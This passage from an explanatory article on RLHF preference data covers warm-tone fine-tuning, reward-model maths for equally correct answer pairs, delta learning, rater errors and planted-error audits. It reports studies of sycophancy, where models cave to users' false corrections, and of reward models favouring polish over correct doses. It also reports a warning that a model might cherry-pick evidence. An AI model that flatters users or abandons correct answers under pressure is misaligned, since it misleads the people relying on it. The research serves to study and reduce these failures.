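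As a control, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. The 2025 preprint included this control for only two models, and the final version added GPT-4o. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, also raised errors, but less consistently.

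Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change only the style of the responses, but the models trained on them gave different content. Even if a developer can separate tone from correctness in a single response, training a model on tone can change both.

### Whether warmth has to cost accuracy

An answer can be kind without saying anything false. The plain zelvamol reply would be just as correct if it opened with "I'm sorry you're still in pain." Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have the same effect. They suggest that models may learn to trade correctness for warmth from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who prefer warmth to correctness.

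Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, attribute the declines to the training data instead. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and used it to train two versions of three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters. One version learned from warm rewrites and the other from the original responses. The versions trained on the original responses often got worse too. Llama lost 9 points on common misconceptions either way, and the DeepSeek model lost 14 points on trivia with the original responses but only 5 with the warm ones.

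This result and the cold control could both be right, though they seem to conflict. The cold control used much larger models and about a tenth as much training data. Small models may lose accuracy when they train on a lot of casual chat, whatever its tone. The controls are also imperfect. Cold answers differ from warm ones in directness as well as warmth, and rewriting a response may change its quality along with its tone.

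Shi and colleagues then trained the same models on 4,803 examples closer to the test questions, with every answer in a warm tone. The table gives the change in each score, in percentage points.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Trivia | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Medical questions | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Honesty under pressure | −23 | −9 | −13 |

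The first three rows are good evidence that a model can be given a warm tone without reducing its factual knowledge, although training on similar questions may have hidden some of the loss. The last row comes from a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked directly. The test has only 125 questions, so Qwen's drop of about 11 answers could be chance, but Llama's drop of about 29 is less likely to be. Shi and colleagues write that warmth is "not the root cause" of unreliability, which fits their results on facts much better than their results on honesty.

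Honesty held up better when the tone depended on the task: warm for emotional support, professional for medicine, and firm where a user might be seeking agreement. Llama's honesty score then fell by 8 points and DeepSeek's by 6, while Qwen's rose by 20. The experiment provides little evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy, because the original Llama already sided with the user in more than 96% of the sycophancy questions, which left little room for an increase. In a single trial of reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, another small model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

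So the loss of factual accuracy seems to depend on the training method, while the tendency to agree is harder to remove. Part of the reason may be that people take agreement as a sign of warmth. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 people across three studies read conversations with a chatbot, and they tended to rate the chatbots they found more sycophantic as more empathetic too. If raters confuse the two, a reward for seeming warm will also reward agreeing, even though a chatbot could disagree kindly.

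### What users missed about GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. That August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. In its notice of the model's final retirement in February 2026, OpenAI explained that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move their work over and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

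Some users were intensely attached to GPT-4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a close friend and had cried all morning. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as more capable, but these users still wanted GPT-4o, so its tone seems to be something people want for itself.

Tone was only part of the protest, though. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts, about 27% of posts expressed a relationship with the model, such as companionship, and 13% described relying on it for work. Some did both, and about two-thirds did neither. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger set of posts by theme, and only 15% were mainly about experiences with GPT-4o. Others were about trust in OpenAI, the handling of the change or the campaign itself.

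The people who posted were also a small and self-selected group. Fortune (2026) reported that by February only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, perhaps 100,000 people. It also reported that some complaints about newer models were about guardrails that discourage close relationships with the chatbot. A user who called GPT-5 cold may have been objecting to those limits as much as to its tone.

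None of this shows whether GPT-4o's tone was good for the people who missed it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment, not as a rational judgment that the new model was less capable. Grief shows that the tone mattered to people, but someone who misses a chatbot may have been less lonely with it or may have stopped calling friends because of it, and could write the same post in either case. To measure the tone's effects, researchers could randomly assign similar users to a warmer or plainer version of the same model and compare their decisions and wellbeing months later.

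## Comparing responses that are equally correct

Developers also choose which responses raters compare, and that choice limits what a reward model can learn, however careful the raters are. If both replies in a pair give the right time for the next zelvamol tablet, the rater can prefer one for its tone, layout or length, but not for being right. The same is true if both replies are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn when to refuse or which format to use, but nothing about subtle errors of fact.

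### Why equally correct answers teach only style

Take a very simple reward model that sees two features of a response, its correctness c (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and its style s (1 if polished, 0 if plain):

r = w_c × c + w_s × s

Training sets the two weights. For each pair, let Δc be the correctness of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and Δs the same difference in style. The gap between the scores is then

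Δr = w_c × Δc + w_s × Δs

To reduce the Bradley-Terry loss, −log sigmoid(Δr), a training step of size η changes the weights as follows:

change in w_c = η × (1 − sigmoid(Δr)) × Δc

change in w_s = η × (1 − sigmoid(Δr)) × Δs

The factor 1 − sigmoid(Δr) is the probability the model gave to the response the rater didn't choose. In equal-correctness pairs, where both responses are right or both are wrong, Δc is 0, so training on these pairs can change w_s but not w_c.

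### How often two answers differ in correctness

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the developer samples two answers independently. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so exactly one answer is right with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Chance that each answer is right | One right, one wrong | Both right | Both wrong |
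|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 98% | 0.01% |

As a model improves beyond p = 0.5, its raters more often compare two right answers. Out of 1,000 comparisons, about 500 can affect the correctness weight at p = 0.5, but only about 20 can at p = 0.99. Even those 20 help only if the rater can spot the wrong answer.

A mix of easy and hard prompts further lowers the share of answer pairs in which only one answer is right. Suppose a model always gets 80% of the prompts right and gets the other 20% right half the time. It is right 90% of the time overall, but only one of its two answers is right in half of the pairs on hard prompts, which is 10% of all pairs. If it had a 90% chance of being right on every prompt, the share would be 18%. In general, the share is 2m(1 − m) − 2v, where m and v are the mean and variance, across prompts, of the model's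 chance of being right.

Two answers from weak models also often match in correctness, because both are wrong. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger and a smaller model answered the same school mathematics or search questions. Across seven pairs of models, only 17.6% to 23.6% of answer pairs had one correct and one incorrect answer, and in most answer pairs both were wrong.

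### How polish can outweigh the right dose

Now suppose the raters have the zelvamol leaflet. When two replies have the same style, 95% of raters pick the one with the right time, and 77% pick the more polished reply when both give the same advice. These raters care much more about whether the time is right than about polish.

Both weights start at 0 and are updated once on 1,000 pairs, each differing in either correctness or style, but not both. Each pair then moves one weight up or down by half the step size. The table shows the net change in units of the step size.

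| Chance that each answer is right | Push on correctness weight | Push on style weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 225 | 135 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 221 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 265 |

With a step size of 0.004, the last row gives a correctness weight of 0.04 and a style weight of 1.06. The plain reply that correctly recommends 8 pm now scores 0.04, and the polished one that recommends 4 pm scores 1.06. The reward model predicts that 26% of raters would choose the safe reply, but about 85% of these raters would.

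From the pairs of equally correct answers, the model correctly learned that these raters like polish. With much longer training on the same data, the correctness weight would keep rising towards about 2.9, enough to outweigh polish. But 20 pairs give a poor estimate of that weight, and without the leaflet those 20 labels would be little better than random. Group normalisation can cause the same problem if every answer in a group is right and the reward includes a style score.

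### Real networks mix correctness and style

A real reward model uses the same parameters to score correctness and style, so a label on a pair of equally correct answers can change how it scores right and wrong answers. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that models can still learn when the responses to a prompt are all right or all wrong. Two right solutions may differ in whether each step follows from the last, and a model that learns to prefer sound steps may get more answers right on other problems.

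*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,500 mathematics problems. It used DPO, in which β × log(probability now / probability under the starting model) replaces the reward model's score. The same 8-billion-parameter model was trained separately on four kinds of pairs: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong, and wrong over right. Its accuracy rose from about 71.1% in all four cases, most with right over wrong (to 73.0%) and least with wrong over wrong (to 71.9%).

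Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. That may be true, but the differences are small, and even training the model to prefer wrong answers to right ones helped, which is odd. Some of the gain may have come from further training on mathematics, regardless of the labels. A run with randomly assigned labels would help settle this.

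Labels can also do harm that nobody would notice by reading the pairs. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked the open model OLMo 3 factual questions, told it in various ways that its correct answers were wrong, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. It switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

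In about half of the DPO data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, while training on them with the labels reversed cut it to 0.6%. Yet Blank and colleagues found no examples of the model giving in to a user's false correction. When only one response in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time.

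This probably happened because the large model is 22.5 times as likely to give in as the tiny one. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in predicted much of the variation in the trained model's rate. The trained model apparently picked up the tendency by learning to write like the large model rather than the tiny one. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious training pairs didn't help, so a developer can't rely on filtering out a few bad examples.

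### Allowing ties and recording how strong a preference is

An interface with no tie option forces raters to pick a side even when they see no real difference. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, from his course on RLHF, points out that allowing ties changes the data a developer collects. But the ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no place for a tie. An extension by the statisticians Rao and Kupper adds a number k, greater than 1:

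P(A preferred to B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + k × e^(r(B)))

The probability of preferring B has the same form, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If k is 5 and the scores are equal, raters prefer A one time in six, prefer B one time in six, and call a tie the other four times. Training on a tie pulls the two scores together. If a rater calls the plain and polished versions of the same advice a tie, the style weight shrinks, whereas a forced choice would usually have increased it.

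Experiments support using a loss that models ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation, but that versions of DPO that model ties avoided this. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on generating video, reports that the ordinary model often gives the two items in a tied pair very different scores, while one that accounts for ties keeps their scores close. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also found benefits from modelling ties, but left larger tests with ties labelled by people to future work.

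A rater without the leaflet may call 8 pm and 4 pm a tie, and training would then pull the correctness weight towards zero. A tie option works better if raters can mark "equally good" and "I can't tell" separately, and the developer drops the pairs marked "I can't tell".

Developers who want to keep the grades from a five- or eight-point scale can add a margin m to the loss, with a larger m for stronger preferences:

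loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The reward model then has to put a larger gap between the scores of two responses when one wins clearly than when it wins narrowly. But a rater can strongly prefer a reply for its polish, so it matters what the grade measures. Lee and colleagues had a language model grade solutions on five aspects of reasoning, and trained only on the pairs with the largest gaps in grade. On hard mathematics problems, training on 5,000 such pairs gave accuracy within 0.65 percentage points of training on all 16,500. The grade for whether each step followed from the one before was the most consistently useful.

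### Pairing right answers with wrong ones

If a program can check the answers, the developer can drop every pair in which both are right or both are wrong. This is wasteful with random pairs, since at p = 0.99 it takes about 50,000 pairs to get 1,000 that differ in correctness. A better method is to sample many answers to each question, check them all, and pair right ones with wrong ones. At p = 0.99, a set of 30 answers contains both a right and a wrong answer about 26% of the time, compared with 2% for a set of two.

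In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this method with Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They sampled 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, built ten pairs per problem, trained on them, and repeated the process with the updated model. They dropped any problem with no wrong solutions. In the third and fourth rounds they made the sampling more random, hoping to still get enough wrong solutions. Accuracy on new problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four.

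This gain depended on both the pairs and an added term in the loss that directly raises the probability of the right solutions. Pang and colleagues reached 73.1% with that term, while ordinary DPO on the first round's pairs reached only 61.8%. Imitating right solutions without using the wrong ones reached only 65.2%, so the contrast between them also helped.

Developers can also create preference pairs automatically for some instructions. Lambert's example is a request to describe the ocean in lowercase letters. The developer sends the request once with the lowercase condition and once without it, then marks the response that meets the condition as preferred. But the two responses may differ in other ways. When Lambert tried a similar request for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", the poem written without the condition was also worse as a poem, so training on that pair would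 reward better poetry as well as following the instruction.

### Matching length and layout

Conversely, if two responses have the same style, Δs is 0 and only the correctness weight can change. An exact match is rarely possible, but a developer can pair responses of similar length, or make sure the chosen response is longer in only about half the pairs.

Responses matched for length can still differ in other ways. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) examined datasets in which one model wrote every chosen response and a smaller model wrote every rejected one. With a pair of Qwen3 models, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time. With two pairs of OLMo 2 models, it was longer 48% and 44% of the time, so length was a poor guide to the label. Yet a simple classifier that saw only formatting, such as bold type and hash marks,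 could still tell chosen from rejected responses to mathematics problems. On a measure where 50% is chance, it scored 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair of models.

Curci and colleagues prove that this doesn't go away with more data. Suppose someone guesses the label from a single feature, such as whether a response has headings, and flips a coin when both responses have it or neither does. Their accuracy will be

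1/2 + 1/2 × |rate in chosen responses − rate in rejected responses|

If the larger model uses headings in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, the guesses are right 80% of the time, regardless of the number of pairs. The gap can also be larger within one kind of task. One model might use more headings than the other for mathematics and fewer for code, so the overall rates match even though headings predict the label well in each.

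### Keeping equally correct pairs to teach style

Pairs of equally correct responses are useful when the developer wants to change a model's style. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) describes how to teach reasoning models to waste fewer steps. The method takes a model's shortest correct solutions, makes them more efficient, and uses the results as preferred responses.

Training a model on a small difference in style can exaggerate that style far beyond the preferred examples. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to prefer responses with three bold section headings over responses with two. The model used an average of 5.9 headings per response before training and 81.1 afterwards, turning almost every word into a heading. Training it to prefer two headings over three instead reduced the average to 1.1. When both responses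 had three headings, the average was 6.1, almost the same as before training.

The labels showed that more headings were better, but the data didn't show how many were too many. A developer who wants a moderate number should also include pairs in which the response with too many headings loses.

### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

The headings experiment was a small test of Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a model can improve by learning from the difference (the "delta") between two responses, even if both are worse than what it can already write. Training the model to imitate responses with three headings reduced its average number of headings to 4.4, while training it to prefer three headings to two raised the average far above 5.9.

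Geng and colleagues' main experiment applied the idea to general ability. They had two small Qwen models answer the same prompts and always labelled the larger Qwen model's response as chosen. They then trained a much larger 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project on these pairs, and its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the project's own preference data, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

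They also prove that this can work in a simple classification problem with two imperfect teachers. Each teacher's judgments combine some truth with its own errors. Subtracting the weaker teacher's judgments from the stronger one's leaves a direction that points partly towards the truth. With enough dimensions, the remaining errors rarely line up with the student's own, so the student improves if training stops before it learns too many of the teachers' errors.

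Labelling the larger model's answer as better can improve correctness only if that model is right more often. Sun and colleagues checked this on pairs where only one answer was correct. The larger model's answer was the correct one in 84.5% to 89.1% of these pairs for search questions, but only about 66% for mathematics, so about a third of those mathematics labels marked the wrong answer as better. Training on these pairs still raised a stronger model's average score on four reasoning tests from 72.5 to as much as 77.2.

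Developers have used delta learning in larger projects. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the model to imitate Qwen3-32B's reasoning made it worse, while training it to prefer that reasoning to Qwen3-0.6B's made it better at mathematics and code. Following this with RLVR gave the best results overall. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), similar pairs at first reduced accuracy. They helped only after the developers switched off two mechanisms that balance work between different parts of the network.

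Preference training can fail with some pairs of models. Geng and colleagues found that training the Tülu model to prefer responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made it worse. They suspect that both sets of responses were so good that training made the model avoid good behaviour. Sun and colleagues saw a similar failure with two search models trained in different simulated environments.

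Curci and colleagues are more pessimistic about using a single pair of models. When they trained a small OLMo 2 model on its original data, in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them, its average score rose by 4.8 points. With responses from a single pair of models, the average change was −0.1. In their other experiments, models trained on single pairs became much better at telling chosen from rejected responses but gained less on benchmarks, which suggests they had learned the larger model's formatting habits. These results conflict with Geng and colleagues', and the two teams used different models, so it isn't clear how often a single pair is good enough.

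Using more models may help. When Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models of varying strength, without a judge, three of the four models they trained gained more than with single pairs. One model's average gain rose from 0.8 points to 2.0. All four still did much worse than with the judged data. But when Sun and colleagues mixed data from three pairs of models, the average was 74.9, below the 77.2 from the best pair alone. Training a separate set of small adjustments on each pair and then merging the three sets raised the average to 79.3.

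## Instructing and equipping raters to judge correctness

A reward model learns about correctness from a pair with one right and one wrong answer only if the rater can tell which is which. Developers can give raters evidence, software or clearer instructions, or they can hire experts, which usually costs the most.

### Factual errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes false statements harder to notice. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers checked the responses for seven kinds of error, using Google or Wikipedia to look up facts. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 themselves.

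| Tone requested | Marked factually wrong by crowd workers | Marked factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The authoritative responses were wrong most often, yet the crowd workers marked the fewest of them as wrong. Even if every response they marked was wrong, they caught only about 9% of the wrong authoritative responses, compared with 57% of the wrong unsure ones. These percentages are rough, because the researchers checked a smaller sample and, as they acknowledge, weren't unbiased judges.

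The crowd workers were paying at least some attention. In the first part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response to a different prompt, and workers scored it lower more than 97% of the time. But they also tended to mark these responses as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then mark errors to match it. When a separate group gave only an overall score, factual errors lowered it much less than refusals to answer did.

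In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write answers with deliberate flaws, then asked people and language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors scored higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so these error rates are out of date. The mistakes that remain are probably harder to spot, so raters may now catch an even smaller share of them.

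### Written guidelines

The simplest remedy is to tell raters what matters most. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors who labeled InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Their instructions for the final evaluation reversed that order: "For most tasks, being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful." Raters could still prefer a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful, except in high-stakes areas such as medical advice. The reward model therefore learned from ratings based on different priorities from those used in the evaluation.

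A rater who had the zelvamol leaflet and followed the evaluation rules would choose the plain reply. Without the leaflet, the rater could easily choose the polished reply under either set of rules, because it looks just as truthful and more helpful. Instructions change what raters prioritize, but raters also need a source for the safe dose.

Ouyang and colleagues also screened applicants on four criteria. Three were about handling sensitive content, and the fourth was how often an applicant's rankings agreed with the researchers'. None directly tested whether the applicant could find a false statement.

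*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) give more detailed rater guidelines for two datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA. HelpSteer2 raters first considered whether a response did what the user asked, then whether it was correct, and then its formatting and clarity. HelpSteer3 raters started from an overall helpfulness rating, which already included correctness, and then considered correctness by itself. Length was normally only a tie-breaker.

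HelpSteer3 raters also had to weigh mistakes by their importance instead of counting them. The guideline gives the example of a question about who won football's Euro 2024. Raters should prefer an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong over one that names England but gets both details right.

Both guidelines also let raters reject a pair in which neither response is valid. In a HelpSteer2 example, the user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. The developers leave these judgments out of training, so raters don't have to mark a wrong answer as preferred.

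The scales for strength of preference separate correctness from style less clearly. In both datasets, raters should choose "much better" if one answer is entirely right and the other has a major mistake, or if the two differ greatly in readability and formatting. In HelpSteer2's most successful training method, a "much better" label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. A large difference in formatting can therefore affect the reward model as strongly as a major mistake.

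### Separate scores and written reasons

A single verdict doesn't show whether a rater noticed a false statement or just cared more about the layout. HelpSteer2 raters therefore scored each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response and explained why.

When Wang and colleagues had a language model sort these explanations, 61% discussed correctness and only 6% discussed style, such as friendliness or persuasiveness. They take this as a sign that their guidance kept raters focused on substance. But raters can't report an influence they didn't notice, and a rater persuaded by a confident tone would probably write that the response was accurate.

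The explanations didn't improve the reward model either. Wang and colleagues used RewardBench, where a model must pick the better of two responses. A model trained to write an explanation and then name the better response scored 88.1, while one trained only to name it scored 90.0. They caution that they had only about 6,600 examples and that more structured explanations might work better. Predicting all five ratings also gave a slightly lower score than predicting helpfulness alone, 92.4 against 93.0. For now, explanations may be more useful for investigating labels that turn out to be wrong.

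Wu and Aji also tried scoring accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made language models better judges, especially of factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' judgments, probably because the models had already learned many of the facts. A rater who doesn't know the safe dose of zelvamol still has to guess, even if the form has a separate box for accuracy.

Giving raters a list of errors to look for can affect their overall scores. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who checked for errors before scoring an answer gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors than raters who only gave a score. The list probably made them give more weight to the errors they noticed, but the result doesn't show that they noticed more errors.

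### Evidence supplied with the answer

A developer can show raters the zelvamol leaflet so that they can check a dose without hindsight feedback. When questions cover many different topics, having the chatbot find the evidence takes less work than having the developer supply it.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and quote passages in support of its answers, which made it easier for raters to judge whether the answers were accurate. Raters preferred the best model's answers 56% of the time when comparing them with answers written by people using the same browser.

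*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that showed raters its evidence. The researchers also divided good behaviour into specific rules and asked raters about each rule separately. On factual questions, Sparrow's evidence supported its answer 78% of the time.

A rater who is given evidence has to decide whether a source supports a claim, which is usually much easier than deciding whether the claim is true. But training may then reward a model for finding sources that merely look convincing. Nakano and colleagues warned that a more capable model might cherry-pick its evidence. For example, the polished zelvamol reply could accurately quote a real page about a different painkiller that is safe to take every four hours. When a mistake could be dangerous, the developer should choose the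 source, even if that takes longer.

### Help from AI

AI can also help raters find errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticise ChatGPT's code. To create training data, contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, so the team knew what a good critique should mention.

Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. But the models also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports.

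False alarms matter more as chatbots improve. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong responses and 10% of right ones. If 20% of 1,000 responses are wrong, the critic catches 160 errors and raises 80 false alarms. If only 2% are wrong, it catches 16 errors and raises 98 false alarms. A rater who believed every objection would then be misled about six times for each error caught.

Letting the AI check facts instead of relying on memory can reduce false alarms. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges web search and code execution. On long factual answers, mathematics and code, the tools improved the judgments in many cases but not all, and small changes to the prompt also affected the results. The study didn't test whether the same tools help people, although a failed code test should be at least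 as useful to a person who can't read the code as it is to an AI judge.

HelpSteer3 raters could search the web but weren't allowed to use language models. A rater who copied GPT-4's verdicts, for example, would pass on GPT-4's bias toward answers written in its own style. Using a model to critique answers is less risky if it points to a particular line or claim and the rater checks that line or claim before choosing.

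### Experts, time and the option to skip

Some mistakes are hard to recognise without training. HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science and mathematics responses needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. About 62% of the raters' explanations for science and mathematics used words related to correctness, compared with 49% across the whole dataset. This suggests that the science and mathematics raters paid more attention to correctness, but it doesn't show how often their judgements were right.

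Agreement between raters is also weak evidence of accuracy, because raters who all believe the same confidently stated mistake will agree perfectly. HelpSteer2 raters initially reached 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair of answers, dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, and then dropped pairs with no overall preference. This raised agreement to 0.88, largely by removing the disagreements.

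Even experts need time to look things up. Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers £0.60 to check a pair of responses for errors, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes reading both responses and checking each for seven kinds of error. That isn't long enough to look up every claim in two how-to guides. Fixed payment per pair also means that workers earn less per hour if they look up more facts.

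Experts are expensive and hard to get at short notice. Lambert describes a small contract for preference data that costs about $500,000 and delivers over six weeks. Buyers have to book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead, and they usually throw away more of the early batches for poor quality. A team that discovers halfway through that its raters can't judge the mathematics may be unable to replace them in time.

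A cheaper safeguard is to let raters skip what they don't understand, as HelpSteer2's raters could. But *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise* (TechCrunch, 2024) reported that contractors working on Google's chatbot had lost this option. Their earlier instructions were to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. The new instructions were to rate the parts they understood and add a note, rather than skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge. Google responded that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms.

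A non-expert can give useful feedback on tone, as long as the developer records it as feedback on tone. If the form has room only for an overall preference, a rater's note that they lack expertise helps only if someone reads it before training. Outsiders can't tell how common such rules are because, according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

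Skipping questions also leaves gaps in the data. Under the HelpSteer3 guideline, raters don't judge requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the zelvamol question would get no label. This keeps guesses out of the data, but a developer who then uses the reward model on medical answers is relying on what it learned from other topics, including what it learned about polish.

### A check with planted errors

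A developer can test whether raters can judge correctness by planting errors in responses. An expert confirms that a set of responses is right, then changes one important fact in a copy of each. The developer mixes these pairs into the raters' normal work and asks them to choose the better response and mark any false statement. The share of planted errors that raters mark is the detection rate, d.

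Some raters will choose the right response without spotting the error. If g is the chance that a rater who misses the error still chooses the right response, and raters who spot the error always choose correctly, then

label accuracy = d + (1 − d) × g

If the two responses have the same style, g is about 0.5, but it is lower if the wrong response is more polished. In the earlier zelvamol example, 77% of raters chose the polished response when both gave the same advice. If raters who miss the error favor the polished response at the same rate, g is 0.23 when that response is the wrong one.

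The last column of the table shows how much higher the right reply would score than the wrong one if the reward model fitted these labels exactly. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this difference is log(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)).

| Detection rate | Label accuracy, same style | Label accuracy, wrong reply more polished | Score advantage of the plain right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 31% | −0.81 |
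| 30% | 65% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 60% | 80% | 69% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 95% | 92% | 2.48 |

If raters detect fewer than about 35% of the errors, most of them choose the polished wrong reply, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Adding raters then makes the labels less accurate. Taking the majority vote of three independent raters raises accuracy from 69% to 77% when they each detect 60% of the errors, but lowers it from 46% to 44% when they each detect 30%.

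Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time on every prompt. About 180 of every 1,000 pairs then contain one right and one wrong answer, as calculated earlier. If the wrong answer is always the more polished one, raters who detect 30% of errors label 83 of these pairs correctly and 97 incorrectly. Raters who detect 90% label 166 correctly and 14 incorrectly.

Planting more errors also makes the estimated detection rate more precise. If raters catch 60 out of 100, the true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%, so label accuracy is probably between about 62% and 77% when the wrong reply is more polished. Estimating the detection rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 planted errors.

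The planted errors should resemble the chatbot's real mistakes. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers nearly always noticed when a response answered the wrong prompt but missed most factual errors, so a developer who planted only responses to the wrong prompt would have thought the workers very reliable. Changing 8 pm to 4 pm is a fair test, but changing it to "last Tuesday" is too easy to spot. The developer should plant errors in both plain and polished responses, because tone affects whether raters notice them, and include some pairs without errors to count false alarms.

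Repeating the test with different kinds of help shows which is worth paying for. Suppose the leaflet raises the detection rate from 30% to 90%, which gives about 46 more correct labels per 100 pairs in which the wrong reply is more polished. If reading the leaflet adds £1 per pair, each extra correct label costs about £2.20. If a pharmacist detects the same 90% without the leaflet but adds £10 per pair, each extra correct label would cost about £22.

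## Measuring how much style drives human votes

A developer can use planted errors to test raters only while it can still choose what they see. When the votes already exist, as they often do, the usual way to measure how much style affected them is regression. It estimates how a response's chance of winning changes with one feature when the other measured features stay the same. The best-known example comes from Arena, a voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.

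### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

Arena's basic ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model with one score for each chatbot instead of one for each response. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the research group behind the site added terms for style:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(b_A − b_B + g_1 × z_1 + g_2 × z_2 + …)

Here b_A and b_B are the strengths of the two chatbots. Each z is the difference between the two responses in one feature, and each g is a style coefficient, the weight that voters seem to give that feature. The four features are length, headers, bold text and lists. For each of them,

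z = normalize((amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B))

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Before normalising, a 40-token answer against a 20-token one gives 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives only 0.02. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

Fitting the model to the votes estimates the chatbots' strengths and the style coefficients together. To separate the two, the regression relies on variation between battles, such as whether a chatbot wins more often when its answer is longer than usual relative to its opponent's. If each chatbot always wrote answers of the same length, the regression could hardly separate a preference for long answers from a preference for the chatbots that write them.

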